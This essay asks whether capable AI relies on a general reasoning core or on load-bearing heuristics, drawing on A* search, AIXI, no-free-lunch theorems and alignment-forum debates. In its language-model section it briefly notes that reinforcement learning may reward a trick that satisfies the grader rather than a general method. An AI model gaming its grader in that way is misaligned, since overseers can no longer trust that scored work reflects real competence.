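# Are heuristics load-bearing in capable AI, or removable flaws on a general core?

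## Heuristics, biases and two pictures of intelligence

A heuristic is a rule or learned response that exploits a regularity instead of computing the full answer. A visitor who walks towards the church spire to find the middle of an unfamiliar town is using one, because old towns tend to have a church near the centre. Human thinking and AI systems are both full of such shortcuts. In AI systems, programmers wrote some of them by hand and training produced many more. When a shortcut keeps going wrong in the same direction, psychologists call this a cognitive bias.

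People who study advanced AI disagree about how much of intelligence consists of heuristics. On one view, the core picture, competence comes from a single general reasoning process that is separable from particular rules and would produce competence in any domain. Biases are then faults attached to this core, and a better mind would not have them. On the rival view, the heuristics picture, competence largely consists of many fitted heuristics, so removing them would also remove the ability.

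A common forecast is that advanced AI will lose its human-like quirks and pursue a single goal. This is roughly what we should expect from improvement if the quirks are removable flaws on a general core. But if they are by-products of the mechanisms that make AI capable, it is much less clear why improvement would remove them.

### Why anyone believes either picture

The best-known argument for a general core appears in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Human brains can do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution never selected anyone for being good at either. Natural selection therefore cannot have produced heuristics specific to these fields, so the ability presumably comes from something more general that evolution favoured for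 other reasons.

Conjecture's *Biases are engines of cognition* (2022), a short essay from a London AI company, explains the same fact differently. It argues that evolution could far more easily pick out local regularities and build responses to them than discover how to reason from first principles, and that enough of these responses accumulated and interlocked to produce human general intelligence. Culture then continued the search. People decide by intuition whom to trust and whom to copy, and copying passes know-how from one generation to the next. On this account, even science relies on whatever regularities people can find. Darwin built his theory on similarities between species and a vague idea that the world was very old, without knowing the molecular mechanism. Astrophysics would then be the latest addition to a very large collection of tricks, most of which no single brain ever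 had to invent.

The essay is about a page long and reports no experiments, so it describes the heuristics picture more than it gives evidence for it. MIRI's claim isn't much better supported. Brains can do astrophysics, which shows that something in them carries over to new subjects, but not that it is a single process.

Neuroscience has a similar dispute. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes one camp that sees the brain as a messy collection of evolved mechanisms, in which learning mostly adjusts existing algorithms, and an opposing camp that credits nearly everything to one learning algorithm. The one-algorithm idea goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. A uniform cortex is compatible with both pictures of intelligence, because the core picture is a claim about the competence that learning produces, and a single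 learning algorithm can learn thousands of separate heuristics.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a similar, mostly unstated divide in AI research. Intelligence realists believe in one universal capacity on which any two systems could in principle be compared. Intelligence pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common scale. The match with the core and heuristics pictures is close but not exact, since someone could think that every mind is a patchwork of heuristics and still be willing to rank minds on one scale. The two sides interpret the same results in opposite ways. When language models get smoothly better at many kinds of task as developers make them bigger, realists see one underlying ability growing, while pluralists see developers getting better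 at their own benchmarks, helped by the statistical regularities in a huge amount of text. Realists attribute failures to a missing component that further engineering will supply, while pluralists take them as evidence that the system is a different kind of thing from a human mind.

Some of this disagreement may be impossible to settle. The desert ant finds its way home over featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, a method that would work very badly in a forest. Pluralists conclude that there is no best way to navigate, only ways that suit particular places. Realists reply that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem, path planning under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is only a category the analyst imposes. More facts about ants would not resolve this dispute, so Oldenburg and colleagues separate the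 disagreements that more data could resolve from those it couldn't. They also allow mixed positions, such as believing in a universal process while testing systems one domain at a time.

A narrower question is easier to answer, namely how much performance a capable system loses when one of its heuristics is removed. If its performance comes from a general core, the loss should be small, because the core can work out what the heuristic used to supply. If it comes from fitted heuristics, the loss should be large and lasting. A core should also carry skill over to unfamiliar problems fairly evenly, whereas a collection of heuristics should perform well near its training and unevenly beyond it. As systems improve, their biases should fade together if they rely on a core, but new biases should replace old ones if they rely on heuristics.

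A third possibility is that a general process makes heuristics and checks them. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis defends an uncompromising form of the core picture, yet describes general intelligence as, among other things, a "heuristics generator". On this account, a general intelligence in a new environment quickly arrives at guidelines for doing well there, without much trial and error. It may follow a learned rule, but only because an outer loop of reasoning has judged that the rule suits the task. Such a mind would be full of heuristics, and losing one would slow it down until it made another, but the process that generates them would be hard to replace.

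Ruthenis thinks this property is all-or-nothing, like Turing-completeness (a set of rules for handling data either can carry out any computation or cannot, and it takes surprisingly little to qualify). But Ruthenis also allows that a newly formed general component might get little computing power and be overridden by instinct most of the time, so the whole system would behave almost exactly like a bundle of heuristics. This makes the view fairly hard to test from the outside. In the discussion under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, one commenter suggested that heuristics come first, and that general intelligence appears once a critical mass of them has built up, together with the concepts they apply to, and some component of that system turns out to be capable of far more than its original job. The commenter argued that if general thinking did not need that foundation,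 the old symbolic AI programs, in which researchers tried to write reasoning down directly, should have worked.

### The rule and the error it causes

Much of the study of heuristics goes back to Herbert Simon's criticism of economics in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon challenged the idea of "economic man", who knows the relevant facts, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which action will lead to the best one. He saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations when a choice is complex. He proposed that they simplify. Someone selling a house, for example, might settle on $15,000 as an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without working out the odds of every later bid.

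Simon thought chess players do something similar. They look for a line that leads to a clearly won position and then check the opponent's replies to it. He tried the method on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, and his method reduced the number he had to examine to fewer than 100. A computer checking a billion continuations per second would need about thirty million years to check them all. Simon also insisted that limits on computing capacity belong among the given conditions of a choice, just as facts about the outside world do.

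In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described heuristics as quite useful in general but sometimes the cause of severe, systematic errors. Their first example is judging distance by sight. The more sharply people see an object, the nearer it looks. This rule is sensible because distant things do look hazier, but it makes people overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them on very clear days.

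A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm of good judgment, often produced by a heuristic used where it does not fit. (Statistical bias is a different notion, the gap between an estimator's average answer and the truth.) In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, the norm was Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone is an engineer are the odds in the pool multiplied by the weight of the evidence in the sketch. Both groups read the same sketches, so the odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, times as high in the group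 told there were more engineers, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers.

With no sketch, the subjects used the pool correctly and answered 70 or 30 per cent. But a sketch with no useful information was enough to move them to 50 per cent, because they then judged by resemblance to a stereotype. Several of the severe errors in this research occurred even when subjects were paid for correct answers. People who knew a lot of statistics avoided elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, but made similar ones on subtler problems when they relied on intuition. Training plausibly adds a check for the obvious cases while the heuristic keeps operating.

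Conjecture's essay calls biases engines of cognition, each exploiting some regularity of the universe. Commenters objected that this describes heuristics. A heuristic is what a person does, and a bias is the error that results. One commenter found it plausible that minds are big interlocking piles of heuristics, but not at all plausible that they are piles of biases. Another defended the essay, arguing that both words describe the same thing from different perspectives.

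The objection is right and substantive. If a rule and its errors were the same thing, every reduction in bias would also reduce some ability, and nobody could keep a useful heuristic without keeping its mistakes. Neither follows from the heuristics picture.

Whether something counts as a bias depends on the norm. *Surviving in an Ambiguous World*, teaching material from the University of Basel, presents error management theory, which holds that evolution may favour avoiding damaging errors over avoiding errors in general. Suppose that ignoring a real fire brings a loss of 100 and running from a false alarm brings a loss of 1. Running is then better on average whenever the chance of fire is above 1 in 101. Someone who runs at a 2 per cent chance will be wrong 98 times out of 100, always in the same direction, but staying put would still be worse on average. This behaviour is a gross bias if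 the norm is accuracy, but not if the norm is least expected loss.

### Load-bearing, removable, and a walk across a grid

A heuristic is load-bearing if removing it lowers performance and nothing else can restore that performance within the same budget of data, time and computation. Otherwise, it is removable. The definition needs the budget because, with unlimited time, a chess player could go through all 10²⁴ continuations, and practically every heuristic would be removable.

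Route-finding programs make this concrete. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), set out to join two traditions. Mathematicians had methods that guaranteed the best route but paid less attention to the computing involved. Writers of heuristic programs used special knowledge of a problem to go faster, and generally could not guarantee the best route. The program that came out of this, A*, keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet examined, and gives each place n a score:

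f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the lowest-cost route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. The program takes the place with the lowest score, scores its neighbours, and repeats until the place it takes is the goal. On a road map, h can be the straight-line distance to the goal, since no road is shorter. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that if h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* always finds a lowest-cost route. Setting h to zero everywhere also satisfies this condition. Doing so removes the heuristic and leaves uniform-cost search, which spreads out from the start in every direction.

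Now take a large open grid, allow steps north, south, east and west, and put the goal 100 steps due east. Uniform-cost search has to examine every square less than 100 steps away before it gets to the goal. There are 2d² + 2d + 1 squares within d steps of any square, which for d = 99 makes 19,801, so call it 20,000. Then give A* the grid distance to the goal as its estimate. Every square on the line between start and goal scores exactly 100. Every other square scores at least 102, because leaving the line costs one step out and one step back. A* examines the 101 squares on the line and stops. (Due east is a flattering case. With the goal 50 steps east and 50 north, all 2,601 squares in the rectangle between tie on 100, and the work depends on how the program breaks ties.)

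Both programs return a route of 100 steps. The heuristic only makes the search faster, so it matters only if time is limited. It can be removed if there is time for 20,000 examinations. With a limit of 1,000, uniform-cost search gets about 21 steps from the start before it has to stop, so the heuristic is load-bearing.

Deleting h is a removal test, which takes a component out of a system and measures the drop in performance. Researchers call this ablation when they do it to a neural network. The test shows only that the system was using the component. On a budget of 1,000, deleting the grid distance wrecks the search, but if straight-line distance replaces it, A* again examines exactly 101 squares. Some estimate of distance is therefore load-bearing here, but it doesn't have to be the grid distance. An experimenter who wants to show more than that a component is in use has to let the system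 rebuild on the same budget and see whether its performance recovers.

In the same example, multiplying the estimate by a factor w greater than 1 changes the score to g(n) + w × h(n) and biases the program towards places that look close to the goal. Suppose towns A and B are each 3 km from the start. A straight road runs 7 km from A to the goal. The road from B winds for 9 km, although the goal is only 4 km away in a straight line. Ordinary A* tries B first, because B's score is 3 + 4 = 7 and A's is 3 + 7 = 10, and finds a 12 km route. Since A's score is below 12, the program then tries A and finds the 10 km route. With w = 2, A's score rises to 3 + 14 = 17, so the program accepts the 12 km route without trying A.

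This kind of error has a limit. Let C be the length of the shortest route. Until the program finishes, some place on that route is always still unexamined but already reached by the shortest way. That place's score, g + w × h, is at most w × (g + h), which is at most w × C. A program that always takes the lowest score therefore can't accept a route longer than w × C. The routes it finds are usually much shorter than that. The error also appears only where the heuristic fits badly. The overweighted program still goes straight to the goal on the open grid, and its bias shows only on winding roads.

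The bias usually makes the search faster. Wilt and Ruml (2012), in *When does Weighted A\* Fail?*, found that raising the weight reduced the work on grids, the Towers of Hanoi and most other familiar test problems. But the extreme case, following the estimate alone, took more work than ordinary A* in one simulated network of cities and in one version of TopSpin, a puzzle with a turnstile that reverses numbered discs.

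The size of a heuristic's error is a poor guide to how useful the heuristic is. The estimate was off by 33 per cent on average for a sliding-tile puzzle where following it worked well, but by only 20 per cent for the TopSpin version where following it failed. Success depended most on how closely the estimate tracked the number of steps left. An estimate that was always a thousandth of the true distance would be wildly wrong, but it would still lead straight to the goal because it would put every position in the right order.

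A bias can also shrink while its heuristic stays in place. Suppose the overweighted program finds its 12 km route and then examines any place whose unweighted score is below 12. Town A scores 10, so the program examines it and finds the better route. Several of the "anytime" programs that Wilt and Ruml mention use overweighted search to get a quick answer, then improve it while time remains. Similarly, the subjects given the personality sketches could have judged who resembled an engineer and then adjusted for the make-up of the pool. A falling error rate is therefore weak evidence that a heuristic has gone, because a system that has a heuristic and a check can behave just like a system without the heuristic as long as it has time for the check.

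### Language models and pure goal-pursuers

Most of the current argument is about large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers processes an enormous quantity of mostly human-written text. At each point it predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. Pretraining doesn't separate good reasoning from the mistakes that people habitually make in writing, since learning either improves prediction. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code, score the results. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, which could be a general method or a trick that satisfies the grader. Developers also train current models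 to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This lets a model try an approach, notice that it fails and try another, so the written reasoning is a natural place to look for the checks that the third possibility requires.

Ruthenis wrote before that last practice became standard, and thought the heuristics picture was true of the language models of the day. In the essay's example, a model reads that a nonsense word, "vulpnftj", equals −1, and correctly gives 3 plus vulpnftj as 2. The word probably never appeared in its training. Ruthenis supposed that the model had a ready-made routine for arithmetic with a blank for the variable's name, and more abstract routines above that one, up to "do mathematical reasoning". Such a model would adapt only in ways that training had prepared. The essay therefore applies the core picture to general intelligence and the heuristics picture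 to a particular system. Whether or not Ruthenis was right about the models of 2023, these views are consistent, because the two pictures could each be true of different machines.

The forecast about a single goal needs one more piece of vocabulary. Give every possible outcome s a number U(s), its utility, for how good it is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action:

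EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

One of the classical rules of rational choice that Simon listed is to choose the action with the highest such average. Economic man was supposed to be able to do this. For example, the house seller might have an offer of $15,000 in hand and, if he waits, an even chance of $25,000 or $8,000. If utility is just money, waiting is worth $16,500 on average, so he should wait. But if he badly needs the first $15,000 and has less use for the rest, selling now may have the higher average utility.

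A pure goal-pursuer is an agent that makes every choice according to its expected effect on one fixed objective. This is a stronger condition than having a general core, because the general reasoner in Ruthenis's essay needs some objective for each step of its thinking but can switch objectives between tasks. A pure goal-pursuer can still use heuristics. A* search, for example, has the single objective of finding the shortest path, and it uses a heuristic at every step. An agent with one goal and limited computing power would presumably use many heuristics. However, it could not keep using one after working out that it no longer served the goal.

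## What a general reasoner would be, and what it would cost to run

The most exact description of a general core is AIXI, a hypothetical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with no knowledge of any subject and no fitted heuristics. It uses a single formula both to learn how its world works and to plan its actions, so it shows what a general core would require if we took the idea literally.

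### AIXI in one line

In each cycle the agent acts, and the world sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. This goes on for m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the action for cycle k as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

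The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that might be generating the agent's world, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U here is a universal computer, which can run any program, and is unrelated to the utility function U above. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the output of program q when the agent's actions are a₁ to aₘ. For any imagined future, the last sum adds the weights of all programs that would produce the agent's past observations o and rewards r, followed by that future. Shorter programs get more weight, with a 10-bit program counting 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI learns by dropping the programs its experience contradicts.

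The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Each Σ to their left averages over what might happen next in the world, each max picks the best action, and "arg max" selects the action that achieves the maximum. A chess program searches in much the same way, alternating between its own moves and its opponent's, but AIXI searches to the end of its lifetime. With only two possible actions and two possible responses per cycle, a lifetime of 100 cycles has 4¹⁰⁰ branches, or about 10⁶⁰.

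AIXI's formula does not include logic or deduction. Hutter expects AIXI to develop them, along with creativity and most other aspects of intelligence, if they help it collect reward, though he says most of these claims still need proof. AIXI chooses every action for its expected effect on total reward, which makes it a pure goal-pursuer.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds given more weight (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, *From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Another agent may well do better in a particular world. The weights also depend on the choice of universal computer U, since a program that is short in one programming language can be long in another. Any universal computer can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so enough experience usually makes the choice unimportant. However,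 some choices of weights prevent AIXI from ever coming to act optimally (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025). For example, an agent might begin almost certain that leaving its room would bring zero reward forever, so it would never leave and never find out that it was wrong.

### Why nobody can run it

No computer could run AIXI, however fast it was. To add up the weights, it would have to determine which programs reproduce the agent's history, and some programs run forever without printing another symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A computer therefore can't always work out whether a program will print another symbol if given more time.

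For some uncomputable quantities, a procedure can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter put AIXI in this class in a 2012 article, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is by default harder to compute than that. One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good, which is very hard to establish. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem with a version that accepts any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best.

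Hutter also defined a version called AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. A computer could run it in principle, but each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰¹.

One approximation that does run learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Its designers replaced the sum over all programs with a much narrower family of models that predict what comes next from recent history, and they had the agent sample possible futures instead of examining them all. Both replacements are heuristics, and the agent could not function without them. Hutter lists smarter planning heuristics among the improvements still to make.

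### No free lunch

A learner needs some preference like AIXI's preference for short programs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. It maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and the learner has to predict where it maps 0.

About 288 quintillion rules (19¹⁶) fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer, including the 0 that most people would say. A learner that treats all rules as equally likely is still guessing at random after three observations, and would be guessing the last number at random even after eighteen. This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorems. The best-known version, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, implies that all learning methods are equally accurate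 on unseen examples if we average over every possible problem and count each one equally. To do better than chance, a learner must favour some patterns before it sees any data. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias, which differs from a cognitive bias because nothing could learn without it.

Experience can't supply the first such preference either. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a huge population of creatures, each born with a random rule. A creature survives each day only if its rule leaves that day's number unchanged. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the remaining creatures have rules that get those three right, but only one in nineteen of them survives a new number on the fourth day. Selection has not made the population any better at new cases. It would have done so if the first generation had contained more simple rules than complicated ones. Ebtekar and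 colleagues think real evolution had this kind of advantage, because molecules readily form simple computing circuits.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues from the theorems that no learner is general in itself, only relative to some range of tasks. That is true, but the range can be very wide. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue that the problems people care about are far from a random draw from all possible problems. They measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. At most one random string in 2⁹⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits, whereas real datasets can be shortened a great deal. They also took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged them as images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks generalised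 well, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, even when the models were randomly initialised and untrained.

There is a mathematical reason to expect that the theorems don't apply to real problems. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* discusses the equivalent result for methods that look for the best option. All such methods do equally well on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the options of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Very few sets have this property. The set of real road maps lacks it, because shuffling the places on a map can put neighbours hundreds of miles apart, and the result would not be a map of any real place.

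So a core needs at least one built-in assumption, but a single broad one, that the world has simple regularities, might be enough for it to learn a great deal. That removes one quick argument for the heuristics picture, that a different tool for every subject is mathematically necessary. Specialised knowledge may still be indispensable. Ebtekar and colleagues show that an ideal learner with a preference for short programs can do as well as any computable method, up to a fixed penalty, but the penalty is large when the other method starts with useful background information. A general learner would catch up eventually, but with limited data it might not do so in time, and then the background knowledge is load-bearing. Their remedy is for the ideal learner to favour programs that are short when the information it already has access to isn't counted in their length. This learner is still a single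 process, but it depends heavily on the information it starts with.

### Working out what you already believe

Even if we gave the reasoner sensible beliefs, so that it had nothing left to learn, it would still have to work out what those beliefs imply, which can take a great deal of computation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain beliefs in which each node is a statement that may be true or false, and the arrows show how the statements depend on one another. A medical network might connect diseases to symptoms, so that a doctor can find the probability of a disease given what the patient reports.

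Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network could be used to solve quickly every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities is NP-hard too. According to a textbook section, *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this is true even if the error only has to be below 0.5. That is a very low standard, because always answering "50 per cent" is never wrong by more than 0.5.

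A puzzle with 300 on–off switches and a long list of rules about which settings can go together shows why even rough answers are hard. We can draw a network in which each switch is a coin toss and a final node is true when all the rules hold. We then estimate the probability that the first switch is on, given that the final node is true, with an error below 0.5. If the switch is on in every solution, the true probability is 1 and the estimate must be above 0.5; if it is off in every solution, the true probability is 0 and the estimate must be below 0.5. If there are solutions of both kinds, either setting works. We can therefore turn the switch on if the estimate is above 0.5, turn it off otherwise, and move on to the next one. After 300 estimates we have solved the puzzle, if it has a solution.

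These results concern the worst case. According to the textbook, real networks often have structure that a program can exploit. For example, two facts may have no bearing on each other once we know a third. When every fact depends directly on at most one other, a program can compute exact answers quickly. A general reasoner could therefore be fast on the problems it meets in practice, if those problems have the right structure and the reasoner has methods suited to it.

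*Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026) suggests that relying on heuristics is principled when we can define exactly what we want and have some reason to believe we can't get it in every case. Bayesian reasoning meets both conditions. Heuristics are not always a sign of poor design, because even an engineer who knew exactly what perfect reasoning was would have to use them.

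### Powerful predictors have to be complex

Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that AIXI has no simple, computable relative that is nearly as powerful, at least for prediction. In his setup, the predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the next digit. It has unlimited time, memory and data, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

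Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. For any computable predictor p, we can write a program that repeatedly runs p and prints the opposite of its prediction, so p gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong. The program is just p plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, and p itself must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

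The theorem sets a minimum for a predictor's complexity but doesn't specify what that complexity consists of, so it supports the heuristics picture less than it seems to. Legg also constructed a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n and is hardly more complex than the minimum. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and predicts with one that agrees with the data so far. Nearly all of its complexity is in one very long number, the count of those programs that go on printing for ever, and it contains no collection of tricks for different subjects.

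Simple predictors can also learn some very complicated things. One that looks for repetition will learn any repeating pattern, even one a million random digits long. And a simple learning method can acquire complexity from its training data, so a model trained on trillions of words may be extremely complex even if its training procedure is short. Legg's theorem therefore rules out a core that is simple, computable and good at everything, but not a simple learner that becomes complex as it learns.

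### The best program for a given machine

AIXI is an ideal that ignores the cost of thinking. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) proposes another ideal, which builds that cost in. Given a machine M and an environment E, the best program is the one with the highest value of

V(l, M, E)

where l can be any program that M is able to run, and V measures how well things go when it runs it. The standard applies to whole programs instead of single decisions. A bounded-optimal program can make choices that look foolish to someone with more time, as long as no other program would do better overall on the same machine.

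Suppose a machine sorts letters that arrive every two seconds. A careful reading takes four seconds and is always right, while a quick one takes one second and is right nine times in ten. If the machine reads every letter carefully, it gets through only half of them. If it reads every letter quickly, it sorts 90 per cent correctly. But if the quick reading also marks a quarter of the letters as doubtful, and all its mistakes are among those, the machine can read every letter quickly and then read the doubtful ones carefully. This takes two seconds per letter on average and sorts them all correctly. The quick reading is load-bearing here because the machine can't keep up without it, but it would be removable on a machine twice as fast, where careful reading alone would keep up.

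Russell and Subramanian claimed that bounded optimality is desirable in practice and that people can build programs and prove they have it. They suggested more cautiously that it might be a useful way to define the whole subject of AI. They also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which requires, roughly, that a program match the best one when it runs on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses similar accounting for agents that learn. It counts the work of reading observations, choosing what to compute and storing the results, and treats building a reusable tool as worthwhile if later decisions benefit enough.

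Under this definition, heuristics can be part of perfect rationality. But the definition doesn't settle which picture is right, because the best program for a large machine might be an enormous patchwork or a compact planner that builds whatever shortcuts it needs. Finding the best program also takes computation, and nobody has a general method for it. The definition does clarify the question, which is how much of the best program would be general under realistic limits.

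### A planner that makes its own shortcuts

A general core can use heuristics if it can generate them with little computation. John Wentworth (2022) explains how it might do so in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He starts with a colleague who, over a couple of years, had to build a prototype of an office, calm neighbours complaining about a party, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The colleague did most of these things only once. Wentworth infers that people have a general-purpose search process, which takes in almost any goal and returns a plan.

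Wentworth points out that people rarely search by listing complete plans and rejecting the bad ones. For example, someone planning a trip to the grocery shop may notice that time is scarce but shops are everywhere, so they first find a gap in their calendar and then choose the closest shop. They remember that frozen food has to go straight home, which rules out the morning.

A planner can ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide to the full one. Computer scientists call this relaxation. For example, someone in a maze can pretend the walls aren't there, which makes the shortest route a straight line, and then try the passages that lead most nearly in that direction. The straight-line distance that A* uses on a road map also comes from relaxation, because it is how far a driver would travel if they could ignore the roads.

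Wentworth also observes that heuristics often depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For someone short of time, finding a gap in the calendar is a good first step whether the goal is a holiday, a meeting or a trip to the cinema. A planner can therefore reuse its heuristics when its goal changes, and make new ones when its environment changes. A planner that can do this quickly is the kind of heuristics generator that Ruthenis describes.

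The weak point is choosing what to ignore. Leon Lang, a commenter, wrote that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction unless the planner already has a good way of breaking problems down. The shopper knew from experience that time was scarce and shops were plentiful. Ignoring the calendar and thinking hard about parking would also have relaxed the problem, but it wouldn't have helped. So the generator seems to need a good deal of learned judgment. Wentworth doesn't expect the generator to work on everything, because solving every problem that has a short description would be NP-hard.

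Ruthenis thinks this sort of planning is fundamentally different from any set of heuristics, however large. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that the world has many levels with their own rules, so that a market, for example, behaves differently from the individual traders in it, and that an agent can't know in advance what it will have to understand next. The agent must therefore be able to model practically anything, and a fixed set of routines will eventually be inadequate. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Ruthenis added that creatures often face new situations, which creates direct pressure towards generality when failure is fatal.

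This is a good argument that fixed routines are not enough. But it depends on what a mind could do in principle, using pen and paper to make up for its small working memory, and Ruthenis treats such limits as merely quantitative. The size of those limits is decisive for our question, because whether a shortcut can be removed depends on the memory and computation available.

Ruthenis also claimed in 2023 that language models could only recombine the abstractions they already had. More recent results are hard to reconcile with this claim. Genewein and colleagues mention AI proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, and of the claim that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down in finite time. Either newer models have acquired something like the general component Ruthenis thought was missing, or learned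 routines can do far more than Ruthenis thought.

### A simple algorithm and a model of the world

In "Foom & Doom" (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead locates the core in how the brain learns. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out and that current language models don't have. He thinks an AI built on it could quickly become far more capable than people, and he fears it would have dangerous motives by default. Part of his evidence is that humans invented language, science and modern industry without anyone to teach them, whereas a language model starts from a huge record of what people have already worked out.

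The size of the genome somewhat supports this view. The human genome has about three billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genes can't specify them one by one. Learning must set most of them, and whatever directs that learning has to be fairly compact. But a compact learning algorithm, like a uniform cortex, is compatible with both pictures, because what it learns may still be mostly heuristics.

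In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent must contain a model of its environment in some form if it can reach many different goals, including goals with several steps, with a limited rate of failure. They did this by showing that anyone who can watch such an agent's choices could recover from them how the environment responds to each action.

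Suppose pushing a door opens it 70 per cent of the time. We offer the agent a choice between two goals: that the door opens at most r times in the next 100 pushes, or that it opens more than r times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. It picks "more than r" when r is low and switches to "at most r" once r reaches 70. We can infer the probability from the point where it switches, even if the agent has no word for it. Goals that cover more pushes let us infer it more precisely. An agent that only looks one step ahead doesn't need a model. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment.

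The proof counts against the view that a capable agent could consist of reflexes with no knowledge of consequences. But an agent can know how the world responds without having a single process that reasons about it. The model that we recover might be a simulation that the agent consults when it plans, or it might be spread over many separate habits that together make the right choices. So the theorem is better evidence for a shared body of knowledge than for a single reasoner.

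### The case for many tools

Wentworth believes that training will produce general-purpose search, partly because it is compact. Storing one method for working out responses would take a network far less space than storing a separate response for each situation. In his view, training tends to find compact solutions because more parameter settings produce them. Search also uses itself to solve subproblems. Planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle includes planning one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, so a process that can accept any goal is useful many times within one plan.

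Ivan Vendrov disputes this in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training). He argues that compactness matters to human programmers, whose time is expensive, but much less to a network that has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Bogosort, a joke program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ shuffles on average to sort 20 items. Vendrov gives the example of a network with 50 steps in a row, 100 million multiplications in each step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Whatever the network uses to compare options, it can't use to produce a better immediate answer. He therefore expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He makes an exception for environments with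 few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes.

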